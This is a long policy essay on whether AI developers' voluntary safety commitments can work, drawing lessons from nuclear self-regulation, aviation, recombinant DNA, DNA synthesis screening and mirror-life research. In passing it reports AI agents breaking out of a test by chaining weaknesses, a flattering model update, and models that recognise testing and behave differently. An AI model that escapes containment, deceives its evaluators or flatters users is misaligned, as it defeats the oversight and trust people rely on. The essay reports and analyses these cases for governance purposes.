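President Trump said he would not slow AI down, and wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", but the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

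On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

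The utilities took nearly nine months to create INPO after the Three Mile Island accident, while the AI companies made a joint promise within about ten weeks. But Taylor and Wolak's account of nuclear power suggests that AI companies should have a weaker motive to restrain one another, and so far that seems to be true. They have little reason to fear that the public will shut down their industry, because the president is urging them on and a large part of the stock market depends on them. They can also become very rich if a gamble succeeds.

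### Who inspects the developers

No industry body inspects and grades frontier AI developers the way INPO does nuclear plants. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports and helps its members share information about risks, but it has no inspectors and no influence over its members' insurance.

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators comes closest to an inspection. Each developer would give a team of outsiders access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report any incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work had begun.

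Letting evaluators into the company could reveal much more than public documents do, because they could watch how models are trained as well as test the finished product. But the company chose to let them in, and under a voluntary scheme it could presumably ask them to leave. Access may also not be enough, as the case of Citigroup's supervisors showed.

Another obstacle is that rivals don't trust the likely inspectors. Anthropic has suggested METR for the role. Olson reports that critics object to METR's financial and personal ties with Anthropic, and that some safety groups employ former staff of the developers and use their models for free. INPO's inspectors also have close ties to their industry, but INPO is in a stronger position than an evaluator favoured by one competitor, because every nuclear utility belongs to it and the federal regulator backs it.

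Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make audits more credible. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body, with government-approved standards, would check the auditors and could remove their accreditation. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first is the best that anyone does now, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Some of the contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which gives them both expertise and a stake in the idea.

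### Arguments over binding rules

On 28 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of competing developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

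Managers were among the signers of this staff letter, though such letters usually put pressure on management. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had helped to shape the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's own statement that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. The letter is therefore good evidence that industry leaders see competition as a trap. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit, because it doesn't specify one.

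Amodei has been more specific. In June he called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue, and wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with five elements:

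- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next;
- a way for government to pace the most advanced work.

OpenAI made its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, found that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risk or who would assess it. A company can sincerely want a single national rule and still benefit if state laws are overridden before that rule exists.

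David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that companies want rules that benefit them. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Even the investor Gavin Baker, who thinks Amodei is sincere, said the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business.

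The charge has some force. Rich companies can more easily afford testing and paperwork, and Devanney made a similar complaint about the large utilities that control INPO. But a rule can be useful whatever its supporters' motives, and not every rule favours large companies. A limit on how fast companies develop the most advanced models would first bind Anthropic and its closest rivals, while a costly licence for every developer would mainly keep newcomers out. Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens, which partly answers the complaint if lawmakers follow it.

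Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, will take, which nobody can yet measure.

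Some of the strongest doubts come from inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

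Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. But their account is specific, and neither company denied it in its published reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face case supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a promise limited to released models would not have covered it.

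### What is no longer voluntary

Some of these promises have become legal duties. Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic counts this as a success for its original policy, which it had hoped would shape legislation.

California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth $2 trillion. The European Commission can impose heavier penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater (The Next Web,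 2026).

A legal duty to publish a framework and follow it still lets the company decide much of the content. It can also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal obligations and calls many of its more ambitious aims public goals, "not hard commitments". There is no evidence that SB 53 caused this, but other developers' lawyers will see the advantage of separating aims from obligations in this way.

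Congress has passed no comparable law. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the White House accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering whether to give it legal force. An executive order of June 2026 likewise describes a "voluntary framework" under which companies may show the government their best models up to 30 days before release.

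That same month, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It then pressed OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and to restrict who could use it. Lawfare (2026) called this a de facto licensing system. A developer that refuses a "voluntary" review now risks having its product blocked. But the government has published few rules on what it requires, so a careful company cannot be sure that its precautions will count in its favour.

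## Arguments from aviation and nuclear power to AI

People who want stricter limits on AI developers often hold up aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow. Their argument usually has three premises:

- AI can cause catastrophic harm.
- Other dangerous industries became safe by adopting certain practices, such as independent inspection and layers of safeguards.
- AI development is similar enough to those industries for the same practices to work.

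They conclude that AI developers both should and can adopt these practices. These are separate claims, because a practice might make AI much safer even if no company had a reason to adopt it voluntarily.

How much an analogy can prove depends on its purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons treaties and power plant safety. Critics object that AI is software, which is hard to detect and control, that it changes quickly, and that it has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that many of the comparisons don't need a close likeness. Researchers can use nuclear history to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, to identify approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. In the 1940s, for instance, governments discussed handing all dangerous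 nuclear work to an international body. The plan failed, but people who propose something equally bold for AI can cite it as a precedent.

Hatz is right about these uses. But having AI companies set up their own version of INPO would mean transferring an institution, and Hatz accepts that a direct transfer requires close similarity.

### How dangerous AI is

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI agents could soon escape human control, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He considered the summer's break-ins typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" in the industry. He wants AI laboratories to have redundant safeguards and careful planning, as airlines and nuclear operators do, so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. His view carries weight because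 he led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches, and he now finds the policies he helped to write inadequate.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also want AI developers to learn from Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, but they reject talk of existential risk from AI as speculative and distracting. They are concerned about harm from particular systems in use, such as an American algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because less money had been spent on them than on others who were equally ill.

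People who agree that the AI industry should learn from older industries can still disagree about what the industry needs to prevent. In aviation, everyone wants to prevent crashes. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can cause unintended damage outside a laboratory, but not how likely a catastrophe is. This evidence justifies taking precautions but gives little help in choosing them.

### Whether those practices made the older industries safe

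*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. It finds that in all four industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that they stay within the limit, and inspectors check. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits.

Nuclear regulators express the limit in different ways. In the United States, an operator must show that the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The French limit is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on numbers and ask operators to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

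A numerical limit applies to the risk engineers calculate, which may differ from the actual risk. According to the estimates Downer cited, serious meltdowns have happened worldwide roughly three to eight times as often as the American limit would allow, although most of the world's reactors were never subject to that limit.

A limit is weaker still if the company controls the calculation. Kroll and colleagues describe how an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could cause heavy losses on its bonds. The bank's risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so they could make the same mistake.

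Behrens and Özcan chose their four industries partly because these already had well-developed systems for managing risk. Their comparison shows what such industries have in common, but not whether the shared features made them safe. To test that, they would also have needed to study dangerous industries without those features. Much of aviation's safety improvement, for example, came from better engines and air traffic control. The contrast between American and European offshore drilling is stronger evidence that regulation matters.

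The older industries also give little reason to expect such practices before a disaster. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only in 1978, after several major dams had failed.

### Four warning signs from past disasters

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) studied the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and found four mechanisms that let standards slip. They argue that all four are now at work in AI laboratories.

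| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence from AI | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger | Laboratories compete with one another, and the United States competes with China | Three of the four works cited for this shift in the burden of proof appeared before ChatGPT |
| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Developers rely on good test scores and uneventful releases, yet OpenAI's agents broke out of a test | The break-out shows that containment failed, but not that earlier successes had made anyone careless |
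| Structural secrecy | Warnings don't reach the people who could act on them | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that their companies put products first | Leaders may have heard the warnings and rejected them |
| Weakened oversight | Regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies | AI developers had little outside oversight to begin with |

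OpenAI's account of the update that flattered users is better evidence of a shifted burden of proof, because it describes an actual decision. The resignations are also hard to dismiss, even if they don't demonstrate secrecy. A company may be in more danger when its leaders hear a warning and ignore it than when the warning never reaches them.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often the mechanisms lead to failure. To show that the mechanisms are widespread, they cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues, but it covered only papers that already used the idea of normalised deviance. Neither the cases nor the review can show whether the four mechanisms are early signs of an accident or ordinary features of working life.

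Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Several developers employ large safety teams and warn the public about their own products. But Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough when the pressures remain. Vaughan's research on Challenger supports their doubt, since the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

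They also propose testing their theory by comparing successive versions of each developer's safety framework with the dates of incidents and of rivals' releases. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If its standards are slipping, the revisions should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive. This is a good test, but a single revision may fit both patterns. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, it cited both careless rivals and tests that had proved hard to interpret. Companies also choose which reasons to publish, so the timing of revisions may be more informative than the explanations.

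### Whether the practices would work on AI

Extra safeguards, like an airliner's backup systems, add protection only if they don't all fail together. If a laboratory has three safeguards that each stop 90 per cent of dangerous errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all three when they fail independently, but one in ten gets through when the same errors defeat all three.

Independent safeguards are hard to arrange in nuclear plants and probably harder in AI, because an AI agent, unlike a faulty valve, can look for ways round them. The agents in OpenAI's test searched for weaknesses and used several in succession. Robinson also warns that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. If so, the same deception could defeat every test a laboratory runs before release. Controls that don't depend on a model's good behaviour, such as cutting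 its internet connection, are more likely to fail for separate reasons.

A safeguard can also cause an accident, as Perrow warned. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a popular security program whose badly formatted update crashed computers around the world in 2024, disrupting transport and financial markets.

Other practices depend on frequent feedback. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what AI companies could learn from aircraft carriers, air traffic control and hospitals. The writer, who had read about the subject for roughly ten hours, thought that some habits would transfer, such as tracking small failures and auditing current practice. But people in those organisations do roughly the same job repeatedly and usually discover their mistakes quickly, whereas AI researchers are often trying something for the first time and may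 not discover a mistake for months. The writer suggested that designing a new aircraft might be a better comparison than flying one. That comparison isn't very encouraging, since Downer found that aircraft designers achieve reliability largely by changing very little.

The post also describes a hospital programme that reportedly reduced serious safety events to zero over nine years. The writer found this hard to believe, partly because the definition of such an event depended on a vague "standard of care". A commenter replied that hospitals can almost eliminate a few easily counted errors while remaining unreliable at much else. An AI company could likewise eliminate the failures its tests measure and miss the rest.

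The same commenter went too far in dismissing nearly all nuclear safety measures as symbolic and unnecessary, given how much fires and shutdowns fell at the reactors Hausman studied. But a practice can become symbolic when it doesn't fit the work. Kroll and colleagues warn, for example, that documents describing a model's training data may turn into a ritual if nobody uses them to make decisions.

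### Whether a safety culture would take hold

The policy researcher David Manheim gives several reasons why a safety culture will be hard to build in AI. People in the field don't agree on what the risks are. The worst harms are rare, lie in the future and would mostly fall on others, so staff get few reminders to be careful. Safety cultures elsewhere rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than unfamiliar ones. AI companies also took their habits from universities, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

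Nuclear power shares some of these obstacles. Meltdowns are rare, and much of their harm falls on people outside the plant, yet nuclear operators became more careful after 1979. They could practise in simulators without waiting for another meltdown. AI developers could rehearse for failures too. Kroll and colleagues recommend incident exercises and "premortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Developers can also base rehearsals on the break-ins that have already happened.

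Start-up habits can also change. Large technology companies already follow a strict discipline called site reliability engineering, which keeps online services running. Its main tool is an error budget. If a company decides that a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may fail for a total of about 43 minutes over 30 days. If the service uses up that time, the engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but Kroll and colleagues explain that doing so is deliberately burdensome and that the company must then hold a review.

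Error budgets show that software companies can let a safety limit delay a launch if their leaders agree to the limit in advance, when no particular product is at stake. But a company loses money and customers when its service goes down, so it is mainly protecting itself. Kroll and colleagues think that outside pressure is necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests. Service failures are also common enough to measure every month, and an error budget would be little use against a disaster that must never happen.

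Disagreement about the risks is a harder problem. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a later post by the same writer as the one on high-reliability organisations, warns that employees who don't believe in a danger will try to get round the precautions against it. Engineers who have sat through pointless tests may also assume the next one is pointless. The writer spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were not emphasising high reliability more, but those efforts gradually stopped.

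Kroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat culture as something a company can install. Some engineering projects appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments with teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the dissent is only part of the procedure. Permission to speak up also has limited value on its own, since engineers did warn against launching Challenger. It matters more whether managers have agreed beforehand that certain objections will stop the work.

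### Proposals for an INPO or an accident board for AI

Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) presents nuclear self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies. Bhardwaj calls these companies "hostages of one another", much as nuclear executives described themselves after Three Mile Island. Nuclear operators feared a shared disaster, which gave them a reason to restrain one another. But Bhardwaj also uses the phrase to mean that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, which gives them a reason to hurry. An AI equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, would work only if companies feared a shared disaster more than falling behind.

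Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They draw four lessons from voluntary safety work in aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make recommendations to AI industry groups and national regulators. They argue that voluntary programmes can let developers contribute their expertise and resources without overburdening them. This is an advantage because outsiders struggle to keep up with the field.

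An AI version of INPO would lack the help that INPO had from an insurer and a regulator. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator, and some scholars think the constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the arrangement working. Frontier AI developers have no comparable insurer, and the White House has encouraged them to regulate themselves.

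Competition is a further obstacle. When the utilities created INPO, most were local monopolies, so they risked little by letting an engineer on loan from another utility learn how they worked. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn how to build a better rival product. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation between governments, which similarly found that sharing safety methods took more trust when the technology was more complex, because each side risked exposing secrets. AI companies would probably need permanent inspectors who never worked for a competitor, but such inspectors might soon fall behind the latest methods.

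Even in the nuclear industry, newcomers have been slow to accept INPO's oversight. The first developer of advanced reactors to join, TerraPower, did so only in July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). If companies that share a fuel and a public reputation with INPO's existing members are hard to persuade, AI developers are unlikely to build an equivalent just because someone has shown them how INPO works.

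Barkett and colleagues prefer an accident board modelled on the NTSB, which is independent of both the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Such a board would not require rivals to inspect one another, and it would need only a few serious incidents a year to be useful. But it would need the power to demand records, and companies would have to keep the right ones. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools automatically keep every version of a program, but companies keep haphazard records, if any, of why they changed its requirements. Investigators could therefore learn exactly what changed before an accident but not why anyone allowed it. The board would also need legal protection, since the US government was able to dismiss the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board within months after they criticised Microsoft.

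Another proposal is a confidential reporting scheme like the one for American pilots. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggested two databases, one where AI professionals could raise concerns and one for users and other people affected by AI. Barkett and colleagues want something similar. Developers would first have to agree on what to report, which is harder for odd behaviour in a model than for a near miss between two aircraft.

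A reporting scheme for AI engineers would also need a different incentive from the one regulators offer pilots, which is some protection for their licences if they report incidents. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear being fired, or being sued for revealing company secrets, so the scheme would have to protect them from both.

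## Biotechnology's voluntary limits from Asilomar to DNA synthesis screening

Airlines and nuclear operators tightened their safety rules mostly after accidents. Biologists have several times agreed to limit work that had not yet hurt anyone, which is close to what people now ask of AI developers. Four of these limits placed very different burdens on the people who had to follow them, and not all four have held.

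### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, yet everyone observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science.

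Scientists lost little by waiting, because the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, which few laboratories had the skills to do. They could also trust rivals to wait, because nobody could get credit for a forbidden experiment without publishing it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met for four days at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines. Experiments that seemed more dangerous would require more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

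From then on the limit was no longer purely voluntary, because a researcher who broke the guidelines could lose NIH money. The NIH withdrew some funding from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried a recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

The guidelines also became a real inconvenience to academic scientists once they were racing to produce human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. The following year a rival team from Harvard travelled to a British military laboratory because it needed stricter containment than it had at home. Hill and Stein later found the same temptation to cut corners among structural biologists competing for much smaller prizes.

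Companies did not have to follow the guidelines unless they took NIH money. Genentech, founded in 1976, was also racing to produce insulin. The drug industry broadly said it would comply, but it objected to revealing trade secrets and to a ten-litre limit on cultures, which was far too small for a factory. The NIH responded with a voluntary scheme that let companies submit their plans in confidence, and it granted exceptions to the limit. Some towns went further. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone within its borders.

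We can't easily tell how faithfully companies complied, because the NIH had no power to inspect them. Companies had good reasons to be careful, since Congress was considering legislation and a scandal could have prompted it to act. But the industry accepted the limits mainly where they did not stop it from making products, and it got the most awkward one relaxed. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that the Asilomar ideas were meant for academic research and that standards for the industry's products came later. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* credits rules from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency with ensuring that private companies complied.

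The NIH relaxed the guidelines for many experiments from 1978. This looks a little like the drift at NASA before the Challenger disaster, but the NIH made its changes publicly, and scientists had by then run experiments to test whether the feared dangers were real. The weakness was that many of the people judging the evidence belonged to a profession that wanted looser rules.

Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later argued that they had reduced a wide debate about genetic engineering to a technical question about containment, which they were best placed to answer. Questions about biological weapons and the ethics of altering people got little attention. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in the late 1970s, but scientists lobbied against them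 and none passed.

*Asilomar Conference* treats self-policing as a success because it avoided both a patchwork of local laws and a rigid federal one. Supporters and critics mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was good. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, use the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists did so during the moratorium, but the guidelines are weaker evidence because a government agency wrote them and could cut off funding to anyone who ignored them.

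### Whether laboratories report their mistakes

Containment also depends on workers admitting that something has gone wrong. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents and five who worked in aviation. Only two of the laboratory workers said that their organisation encouraged them to report incidents. Another 12 had a reporting system but used it only for serious events, and one had no system.

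The laboratory workers feared that if they reported an accident, they would be blamed, be thought clumsy or even lose their jobs. Some had noticed that a report usually led to another rule. When vials containing HIV burst, some of the liquid got into one worker's eyes. The worker, who was not wearing the required goggles, hesitated to tell the supervisor even though prompt treatment might have mattered. One supervisor who encouraged reporting found that the team took two or three years to stop seeing it as a bad thing.

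The aviation workers said that the law required their employers to treat honest mistakes as a chance to learn, and that failing to report was itself a breach. The interviews agree with the surveys of hospital staff and pilots but are much weaker evidence, because Vijayan recruited people from a personal network and asked laboratory workers whether they were afraid to report, but asked aviation workers how organisations could overcome such fear. The interviews show convincingly that some laboratories never hear about their near misses, but not how common this is.

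### Checking orders for DNA

A biologist can now send a genetic sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. This has made research much faster, but it could also help somebody make a dangerous virus. In DNA synthesis screening, suppliers check what each customer is ordering and who the customer is.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies began screening DNA orders without a legal duty to do so. A 2004 US law set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without permission, and suppliers worried that they might unknowingly help a customer break it. Two years later a newspaper exposed lax checks in the industry, and suppliers realized that a scandal at one company could hurt them all. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to get sensible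 regulation in place before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 the gene synthesis industry went through what Nature called a "standards war". A group founded by German companies had drafted a code under which software would check each order and a human expert would examine any worrying match. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then announced a faster and cheaper method with no human review. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies were already doing, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. That November, the same two companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol did require human review. In a small industry with a few prominent companies, criticism was enough to keep competition from lowering the standard.

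Members of the consortium agreed to:

- check every sequence and every customer;
- have an expert review possible matches with dangerous organisms;
- refuse and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for eight years.

Screening software need not cost much, since two non-profit projects now give it away. The expensive part is paying experts to investigate matches, most of which turn out to be innocent. These reviews now make up a larger share of the cost of an order, because the price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of an expert's time. For example, a hypothetical $40 review would add 4 per cent to the cost of a $1,000 order, but 40 per cent if the same DNA sold for $100.

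A supplier that skips screening saves money, while most of the harm from a misused order would fall on strangers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some companies skip it to reduce costs, which puts those that screen at a disadvantage. This is free riding, and the consortium can't do much about companies that never join. Large suppliers commonly screen, but smaller ones are inconsistent. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify.

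American policy has moved slowly from advice towards requirements. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and a review five years later found that most suppliers were following it. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in April 2025. President Trump cancelled that framework in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months.

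The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, is stronger than the old one. Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded life scientists will have to use screening software that a government standards agency has verified. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes these rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and notes that the agency's work still depends on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford also worries about the agency's funding, but he called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

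The table shows where the rules stand, drawing also on Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
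| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every supplier selling in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over other provisions on genetic modification | Private suppliers, if the bill passes |

American policy can influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies have a reason to meet American standards. China has no national screening policy, but BGI, one of its largest suppliers, belongs to the consortium.

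The American policy does not cover privately funded customers, who account for about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Major American suppliers have therefore endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by suppliers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, called for a similar requirement on behalf of life scientists and "builders of AI and biotechnology".

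The suppliers' position makes economic sense, because a company that already screens gains if its cheaper rivals have to do the same. A supplier may also find it easier to defend itself in court if it can show that it followed an official standard. These incentives don't make the companies insincere, since they were screening before anyone could force them to.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly written law might protect large companies from competition. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform standards would do the opposite. They also cite a British estimate that screening yields roughly £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That figure can't be very precise, because it depends on how often people would misuse synthetic DNA without screening, and there are hardly any cases to count.

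### AI models for biology

Some AI models work with proteins or genomes instead of ordinary language, and scientists use them to design new molecules. In March 2024 more than 90 protein scientists published a set of voluntary commitments on such models, including a promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Nobody checks whether the signers keep this promise. It was sensible, but it required little change from them because most large suppliers already screened orders.

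A few developers have given up some of their models' usefulness to reduce the risk of misuse. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a genome model it released in 2025. This made the model less useful for some legitimate work on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, also removed some data on viruses and toxins before training the open version of its model ESM3.

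Such precautions are rare. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models and found that only about 3 per cent had any safeguards. Many of the rest probably need none, because they do harmless tasks, so the figure overstates the problem. But there are far more developers of these models than of the largest general-purpose ones. Many are university groups that have no safety staff, publish their models for anyone to use and cannot control them after release. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the government evaluate the most advanced models itself, including non-commercial ones.

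### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but some scientists had hoped to, partly out of curiosity about how life works.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise the bacteria, and that the bacteria might spread without natural enemies. They wanted the work to stay off limits unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support it. Requiring that evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, as regulators did when they grounded the A320.

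Some members of the group gave up plans of their own. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota stopped work towards a mirror cell, for which she had received a government grant. These sacrifices were modest, because the group judged that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so companies and investors had no products or money to lose. The group also left scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

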